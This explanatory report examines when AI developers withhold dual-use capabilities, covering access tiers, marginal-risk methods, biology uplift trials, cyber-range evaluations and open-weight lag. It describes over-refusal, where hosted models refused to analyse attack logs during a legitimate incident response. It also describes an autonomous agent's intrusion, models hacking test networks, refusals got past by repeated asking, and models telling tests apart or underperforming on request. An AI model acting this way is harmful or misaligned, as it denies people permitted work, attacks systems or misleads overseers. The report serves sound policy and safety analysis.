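# Withholding Beneficial Dual-Use AI Capabilities: Limits on Proliferation and the Costs

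## What it means to withhold a dual-use AI capability

A dual-use AI capability is something an AI system can do that serves both beneficial civilian purposes and harmful or military ones. Skill at finding software flaws is one example, because it helps engineers patch flaws and intruders exploit them. Both do much the same work to find a flaw, so a tool that speeds up one speeds up the other. The same problem arose before AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software masses of random input and watch for crashes. When fuzzers came into large-scale use, some people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, recall in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that this did happen, but that fuzzers still became a basic tool of defence. They describe the same double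 effect in AI, where the general improvements that made a new model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

Beneficial and harmful uses are no easier to separate in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, for which scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. A request for help with that step looks much the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning an attack.

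Withholding a dual-use AI capability means deliberately delaying, restricting or removing civilian access to it when it already exists or someone could build it. The usual aim is to slow proliferation, the spread of the capability to more actors, including hostile ones. Withholding must be deliberate, so it does not include cases where a hospital cannot afford a model, even if the hospital's patients lose just as much.

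### Where the model runs, and what it adds

A provider's ability to withhold a capability depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and users send requests to them. The provider can monitor requests, refuse some of them and cut a user off. With open weights, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it.

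Developers have options between withholding a model entirely and releasing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, sets out seven levels of access. Google's Flamingo is at the closed end, since outside users cannot interact with it at all. Next come models that people can reach only through an app, then models that other companies' software can call, then models that customers can fine-tune (train further for their own needs) without holding the weights. Meta's Llama 4 is more open than these because anyone can download its weights.

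People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, since the weights are what a person needs to repurpose the model.

A hosted model can also have a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects risky requests or outputs and blocks or reroutes them. A harmless request that the classifier blocks is a false positive.

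Arguments about release often rely on the idea of marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and knowledge already allow. A model that repeats what any textbook contains adds very little risk, even if its answer looks alarming. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound over successive releases, so that each release looks acceptable while the total risk grows substantially.

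### From blocking a request to releasing nothing

The mildest way to withhold a capability is to block some requests and answer the rest. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers sent cybersecurity requests and most biology and chemistry requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic expected the classifiers to catch many harmless questions, but accepted this because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the safeguards.

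Trusted access gives fuller use of a model to people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same underlying model offered with two different sets of safeguards. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

In a staged release, a developer gradually gives access to more users or makes more capability available. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019. In June 2026 it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request and put off the full public launch, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

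Developers can also intervene earlier by leaving data out of training. A model trained without the virology literature has little knowledge of virology for a determined user to extract. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering out harmful material was ten times more effective at preventing malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, though filtering may also remove useful abilities. Training a separate model for each kind of user would be the cleanest solution, but it costs too much. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests a cheaper method, GRAM, which isolates fields such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics during training so that a developer can offer different versions according to trust and need. The tests used models of up to 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

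Keeping the weights private is stricter in one respect because people outside the developer can't run or alter the model on their own, although they may still use it as a service. OpenAI does this with GPT-5.

Under government licensing, the state grants permission instead of the company. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, an options paper from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, lists several versions, including licences for firms that receive weights and official review before weights are released. The United States applied a licence rule to hosted models in June 2026, when it put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls within three weeks.

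At the strict end, the developer releases nothing, as Google did with Flamingo.

This order is rough, because a licence that every applicant receives restricts access less than a classifier that blocks a whole field of science. Developers also combine the forms. Fable 5, for example, had private weights, classifiers and a trusted-access tier.

### What a decision-maker can take back

The forms of withholding differ a good deal in how easily anyone can correct a restriction that turns out to be needless or a release that turns out to be dangerous.

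| Form of withholding | Loosening it later | Tightening it again |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking some requests | Adjust the classifier | Adjust it again, for all users at once |
| Trusted access | Admit more users | Close accounts |
| Staged release | Move to the next stage | Possible until a stage includes the weights |
| Leaving data out of training | Train further on the missing material | Train a new version; published copies keep what they learned |
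| Keeping weights private | Publish them | Impossible after publication |
| Government licensing | Grant licences or drop the rule | Restore the rule; copies already abroad stay there |
| No release | Release by any route above | Depends on the route |

Publishing the weights is the step that nobody can reverse. Özcan and colleagues say it has "no undo button". A site that hosts models can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. The developer also loses the ability to fix the model, because nobody has to install an update. Users can fine-tune the safeguards away, sometimes by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to ordinary tasks.

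Publication therefore also rules out most of the other options, because the developer can no longer rely on a classifier it controls, limit access to approved users or hold anything back for a later stage. This is a hard case rather than simply a bad idea because the benefits, like the risk from attackers, come from people being able to use the model without the developer's permission. A clinic can run the model on its own computers and keep patient records in the building. A small team can adapt it to a minority language that no large company serves, and outside researchers can inspect it for faults.

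Hosted access is easier to take back, but the capability may already have spread. A competitor can collect a hosted model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation, and withdrawing the service later does not remove the copy. Anthropic treats distillation as a proliferation risk in its own right and reroutes requests that look like part of an attempt. Attackers could also steal the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

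Delay also has irreversible effects. A developer can lift a restriction later, but researchers and network defenders cannot recover the time they spent without the capability. The option to release later is therefore not enough to make withholding the safe default.

### Who decides

Developers make most of these choices, since they design the service and hold the weights. Much of the academic work takes this for granted. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews three well-known proposals on staged and controlled access and notes that all three concern a developer's decisions about its own interface. The paper's own scheme would have regulators run the access tiers instead.

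Companies' commercial incentives are a reason to involve someone else in decisions about release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical comparison of release policies, observes that restriction protects a company's subscription revenue whether or not it protects anyone's security. A company that keeps that revenue and bears none of the defenders' losses may restrict too much. Companies may also publish weights too freely to win users or undercut a rival, because other people bear the harm from misuse.

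Governments can ask or order developers to withhold a capability, or require a license for it, but only within their jurisdiction. NTIA notes that if other countries capable of building such models do not restrict them, the risks persist whatever the United States does.

Data holders get less attention, although they act before a model exists. UK Biobank, which keeps health and genetic records from about half a million volunteers, vets researchers before giving them access to individual records. So does dbGaP, a US archive of genetic studies. An archive that keeps dangerous biological data out of training sets can withhold a capability from every developer who needs that data.

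### What delay buys

The argument for withholding is mostly about timing. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, because developers will use it to fix flaws before software ships. But they worry that attackers could gain more before then if laboratories release models carelessly. Anthropic therefore gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders first.

 

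<!-- Correction: the marker around "sounds necessary" in the paragraph above is malformed; its label should be S16. -->

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) was responding to Anthropic's claim that the software industry needed time to prepare.

One argument against withholding a capability is that it can make defenders wait longer than attackers. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or turn to a comparable foreign release, while a volunteer who maintains a software library usually can do none of this. In Commey's model, restriction gives sophisticated adversaries a net advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

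An incident from July 2026 shows how a restriction can block people defending against an attack. An autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The team first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. This is one case, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long it takes to get them overridden.

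Commey also does not conclude that release is better. Restriction delays opportunists most, because they would misuse a freely available model but could not steal one, and they have almost no substitutes. Whether withholding is better than release therefore depends partly on which attackers matter for a given capability. Withholding may work well if the main danger comes from amateurs, but it may mostly burden legitimate users if the danger comes from states.

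Other critics doubt that anyone can withhold a capability for long without unacceptable sacrifices. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. By contrast, anyone can copy a file of published model weights. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, would rather use "adaptation buffers", the time before a capability spreads widely, to prepare. Advocates of delay also want that time for building defences, so they differ from Toner over how much effort to put into extending it and how much into using it.

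### The questions to answer

A developer or official considering a restriction has to work through the questions below in order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if a release would not increase misuse, there is no security case for withholding it.

1. What would the release add to misuse, beyond what existing models, tools and knowledge already allow?
2. How soon will hostile actors have an adequate substitute, meaning another model or method that serves their purpose well enough, and how soon will defenders?
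3. How readily would the civilian capability become a military one?
4. What do excluded or delayed users lose in the meantime?
5. Can selected defenders have the capability first, and will they put protection in place before it spreads?
6. Which form of restriction fits the case, whether the concern is a field such as virology, the publication of weights or a foreign buyer?
7. Who gets access, on what evidence, and what event ends the restriction or reopens the decision?
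8. How do the available options compare once someone puts numbers on these answers, and how far does the ranking change when the numbers do?

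## Establishing what a release would add to misuse

A release adds to misuse if it lets someone do harm that was out of their reach, or makes an attack cheaper, faster or more likely to work. A developer can estimate how much it adds in four steps:

1. Name the attacker, the harmful task and the ingredient the attacker lacks.
2. Set a baseline, meaning what that attacker can already do without the new model.
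3. Measure how much better the attacker does with the new model.
4. Ask what else the attacker still needs before anyone comes to harm.

The third step gets most of the attention because it produces scores, but those scores are hard to interpret without the other three steps.

### Naming the attacker and the gap

The claim that "terrorists might use it" is too vague to test because it doesn't describe the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A state weapons programme with trained virologists may be stuck on a single technical problem. Advice that solves it might do nothing for a lone amateur, who probably lacks the training, the laboratory and the materials.

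The attackers who gain most from a release are capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the developer releases. A scientific insight mostly helps strong groups that had nearly reached it on their own, while model weights help people who couldn't afford to train a model. An AI agent that carries out a whole intrusion extends the zone to people with very little skill, since they hardly need to understand the attack.

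### Setting the baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a six-part method for assessing marginal risk. The method was written for open-weight models, but most of it also applies to hosted ones. The analyst names the threat, describes the risk that exists without the model and the defences already in place, and only then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk. The analyst then judges how easily defenders could adapt and lists the uncertainties and assumptions.

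Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these six parts and found six of the studies incomplete. They think this explains why the debate had been so contentious, since researchers were analysing different parts of the problem under different assumptions. The incomplete studies could still be correct, but on their own they did not show that open models had made anything worse.

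The method can lead to different conclusions for different misuses. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had fuzzers and free hacking toolkits, defenders could run the same tools first, and the researchers knew of no malicious users who had automated the search with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with image editors, but fine-tuned open models let unskilled users make them of a specific person, and there were already victims.

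The cyber judgement applied to the models of early 2024. It also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Such assumptions can stop being true, which is a good reason to record them.

A developer also has to decide what to compare the release with. The obvious choice is the world as it stands, but someone deciding whether to publish weights might instead compare publication with a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted service is safe, because people get around its safeguards too.

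A release is harder to judge when a rival is about to release the same capability. If only the marginal effect counts, the developer who goes first adds almost nothing to misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Their advice makes sense for a capability that only a few developers have, because each can otherwise excuse a release by pointing to the others. It is less convincing once the weights of a comparable model are public, since restraint will not then remove the capability.

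Some marginal risk is not by itself a reason to withhold a capability. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, account for what is lost by not releasing, or cover unforeseen dangers.

### Who gains more from the same knowledge

The same release may help defenders, so the analyst needs to estimate its effect on both sides. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from each other, and whether attackers have the skill and resources to apply it. They also ask whether attackers could use defensive knowledge for attacks, for instance by practising evasion against a detection system. Their questions about defenders are whether they already had the knowledge, how many people will work on a remedy, whether a remedy exists and how hard it would be to spread.

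Software flaws do well on this test because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it. A lock weakness that a researcher published in 2003 was harder to fix. It let someone with one ordinary key to a building work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Some viruses are worse still, because there is no vaccine for them, so publishing how to make such a virus does little for defence. Publishing research on enriching uranium also does little for defence, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build better shelters.

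By this reasoning, skill at finding software flaws is a better candidate for release than skill at making pathogens. But this advantage depends on somebody installing the patch. Old hospital equipment rarely gets updates, so its flaws are more like those of the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe also warned AI researchers not to copy the disclosure practices of computer security, because much AI misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch. Their example is a fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone.

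### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) provides the most direct public measurement in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody received a protocol, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

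The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carried a fluorescent marker. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that was not significant.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they added afterwards, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both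 groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which is not surprising for skills that people learn by watching.

The null result is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rough doubling in the share of people who finished, from 18.8% in the internet group to 40.4% in the AI group. So few people finished that the data are consistent with an AI-group success rate anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial cannot rule out the doubling. The researchers calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

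A result for the models of mid-2025 also doesn't settle the question for those of late 2026. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and unsuitable reagents, and better models can correct that kind of error, even if they can't supply manual skill. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that already make fewer such mistakes. People are also learning to use AI better, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The researchers advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate. However, participants didn't have to equip a laboratory or buy materials, so a real amateur would face more obstacles than they did.

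Results from novices don't show how much a model would help experts either. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model may help them more, even though they need it less. The type of task matters too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. This is compatible with the laboratory trial if AI helps much more with planning than with bench work. The laboratory result would then be the better guide for an amateur working alone, while the protocol-writing result may be the better guide for a group that has a skilled technician but no plan.

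### What developers could not rule out

In their own biology assessments, developers ask whether they can rule out serious help, which is a much harder standard to meet than finding no significant effect. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

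None of this contradicts the laboratory trial, because failing to rule something out is not evidence that it happens. The disagreement is mostly over whether developers should need proof of harm to withhold a model or proof of safety to release it. Developers would release nearly everything under the first standard and may release nothing under the second. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If Krueger is right, developers who can't rule out harm must either withhold every capable model or release such models with restrictions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology blocks.

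### Cyber tests on the leading closed models

Hacking is easier to measure than biology because the model can do the whole job itself on a computer. The AI Security Institute, a government body, runs two main types of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. In cyber ranges, it must attack a simulated network of many machines, which takes dozens of connected steps.

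No model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in a later comparison OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%. These scores can't be used to rank GPT-5.5 against Mythos Preview, because the institute's two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than the gap between the two models.

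The ranges are closer to a real intrusion. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the model starts without any passwords and must get through around 20 machines to reach a protected database. Cooling Tower adds industrial control equipment. The institute then built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps as a harder test, with stronger security controls and no planted route in.

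| Model | Published | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Cooling Tower | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
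| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute published the latest results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The count for GPT-6 Astra covers only the runs that finished.

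Money is no longer much of an obstacle. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to solve Zero Energy, and that its fastest run cost about $50. The institute also saw the models build and repair their own tools for the first time in its ranges.

### From a test score to a real attack

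Even these scores measure less than a real attack requires. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model begins with access to the network, which a real intruder has to gain first. Nobody is defending those two networks, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

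Zero Energy answers part of that objection. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had no security team watching either, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The security firm Irregular reached a more cautious result for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not break into any fully hardened target. Irregular still thought attackers could use it to do meaningful damage to real systems. An attacker who needs to stay hidden would find the model less useful than its network score suggests.

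Benchmarks can also become less informative over time. OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, the model scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score probably better predicts how the model would do against recently discovered flaws.

Some sceptics doubt that benchmark scores predict harm at all. Epoch AI, a research group, reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This counts against the more dramatic forecasts, but it is weak evidence that the risk is small, because attackers take time to adopt new tools and a successful intrusion can stay hidden for months.

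A test result may also overstate what a release adds if the test was run without safeguards. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards on the models that attacked Zero Energy, so it measured what they could do without the restrictions the public would face. In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got through, and an attacker can try again until the provider closes the account. If a developer plans to publish the weights, the result without safeguards is the relevant one.

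### Weak tests and sudden jumps

Other errors, such as giving a model too little time or poor tools, can make it look safer than it is. The AI Security Institute limits each of its smaller cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over the years, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can handle. On its ranges it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

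The software around a model can also make it more capable. The institute found that in late 2024, the best outside tools for planning and running tasks raised average success on a set of programming problems by almost 40% over the same models with minimal tools. Attackers can build such tools after a release, so testers should try the model with the best ones available beforehand.

The model may also behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. The AI Security Institute found that models could underperform when told to, but had seen no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

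Finally, models can gain abilities between one test and the next. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. As the table shows, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower in April, but a newer version could by May. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while its successor GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that finished.

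OpenAI's ratings of its own models rose just as quickly. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical". A model can reach "Critical" by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, and in November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch.

A developer who waits until a model is close to a threshold may therefore have no time to prepare safeguards. It is safer to start preparing them at a level well below the one that would cause alarm, and to test versions of the model during training, not only the finished one. Harder tests would also help, but they take time to build. The institute spent five months on Zero Energy, a test that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected to last much longer than it did.

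## Estimating how soon others will have the same capability

A restriction on a model is useful only until the people it excludes get the same capability some other way. A harder test of the model measures what it can do, but not how long those people will take to find a substitute. The substitution rate is how fast an actor obtains an adequate substitute, and its inverse is the average wait.

Each rate applies to one actor and one task. Commey points out that a model can be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. So there is no single date on which China or criminals "catch up". A group that only needs to find flaws may have an adequate model long before any rival laboratory matches the withheld model overall.

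### Routes to a substitute

Independent development is the hardest route to block because another laboratory needs nothing from the first developer. It can train its own model to the same level if it has chips, data and skilled researchers.

Distillation, or training on a hosted model's answers, is usually cheaper. The copier still needs a reasonably good model to start from, and can only copy abilities that appear in the answers. Developers also distil their own models openly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 along with six smaller distilled versions, which need much less hardware. Secret distillation is harder to measure, because outsiders can rarely tell from a finished model how much of its ability came from training on a competitor's answers.

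Anyone who steals the weights or obtains them through a leak has the original model rather than an imitation, and avoids the cost of training. Others can use the original model without having the weights by going through an intermediary, such as a reseller or front company with an approved account, at least until the provider notices and closes the account.

Unlike the other routes, a rival's release gives everyone the capability at once, including people who could never have trained, copied or stolen a model. It is also the easiest route for outsiders to put a date on, so most available measurements concern it.

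How a company withholds a model affects how others can get the same capability. If nobody outside the company can query the model, outsiders can't collect its answers for distillation or resell access to it. They could still steal the model, develop the capability independently, or get it from a rival's release.

### A constant-rate model

The simplest way to turn these routes into a forecast is to assume that an actor who still lacks a substitute always has the same chance of getting one in the next month. If λ is the rate per year, the chance that the actor has a substitute by time t (in years) is

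1 − e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ.

Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated attackers acquire a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At these rates, 38% of the attackers and 30% of the defenders would have a substitute after six months, and 61% and 50% after a year. The average is a little misleading, since an attacker has an even chance of acquiring a substitute within nine months.

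The same formula can be used to calculate what a release would add. A year after release, the capability makes a difference only to those who would otherwise still lack it, which in this example is 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders. If both sides find the capability equally useful, release adds more to the defenders. It adds more to the attackers when the defenders have better alternatives. With a rate of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, Commey calculates that release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

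When an actor has several independent routes to the capability and any one is enough, the rates add. For example, invented rates of 0.1 a year for theft, 0.3 for distillation, 0.2 for independent development and 1.0 for a rival's release add up to 1.6 a year.

| Routes open to the actor | Total rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.6 | 7.5 months |
| All except theft | 1.5 | 8 months |
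| All except distillation | 1.3 | 9 months |
| All except a rival's release | 0.6 | 20 months |

Perfect security against theft would delay this actor by only two weeks on average. To judge whether a protective measure is worthwhile, a developer therefore also needs to estimate how soon the actor could get the capability by other routes. The answer can differ between actors, because theft may be the main route for an intelligence agency whose country has no capable laboratory.

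Adding the rates is wrong if the actor needs several things together. Someone who needs weights, chips and a skilled operator has to wait for whichever comes last. The routes may also not be independent, since one published training method can speed up several laboratories at once. Commey's model leaves out common shocks like this.

The constant rate is a doubtful assumption. With an average wait of six months, the formula gives an actor a 15% chance of having a substitute within the first month and a 14% chance of still lacking one after a year. For a rival that has to train a model, the first figure looks too high because training takes months, and the second looks too high because training gets cheaper over time. Commey suggests that later work could use a Weibull distribution, which allows the rate to rise over time. The simple formula is good enough for comparing actors or routes, but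 not for choosing which month to lift a restriction.

### How far open-weight models lag

The most detailed public measurement of a rival's release comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. For each open model, AISI looked for closed models with similar scores and counted the months between the release dates.

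They first used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen suited a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

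The models also attacked simulated networks, including The Last Ones, the 32-step company network described earlier. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models even when new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

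Together these results give a lag of 4 to 7 months. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the researchers got past this by asking again a few times.

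The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. But AISI warns against assuming that the lag will stay the same. The open models had matched only closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. The four-month lag was measured against steadier progress, so open models may take longer to match these jumps.

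The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, also examined GLM-5.2 and got a fairly similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, again a lag of four months. The model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. A lag measured in one field may therefore be wrong for another, and AISI says that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities.

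### Kimi K3 and the hardware it needs

The next open model, Kimi K3, came a month later. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, offered it as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. In between, the British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models.

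On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so an open model could now sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once it was inside.

Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. These tests are preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

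Commey uses Kimi K3 to show that people may be unable to use a model they can download. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, published in 2025, runs on one. A state agency can probably get 64 accelerators, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a software library almost certainly can't. They could pay a company to host the model, but they would again depend on a provider and have to send it their data. Such a release can widen the gap between well-funded attackers and ordinary defenders, at least until someone distils a smaller version.

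### GLM-5.3 and the measurements of autumn 2026

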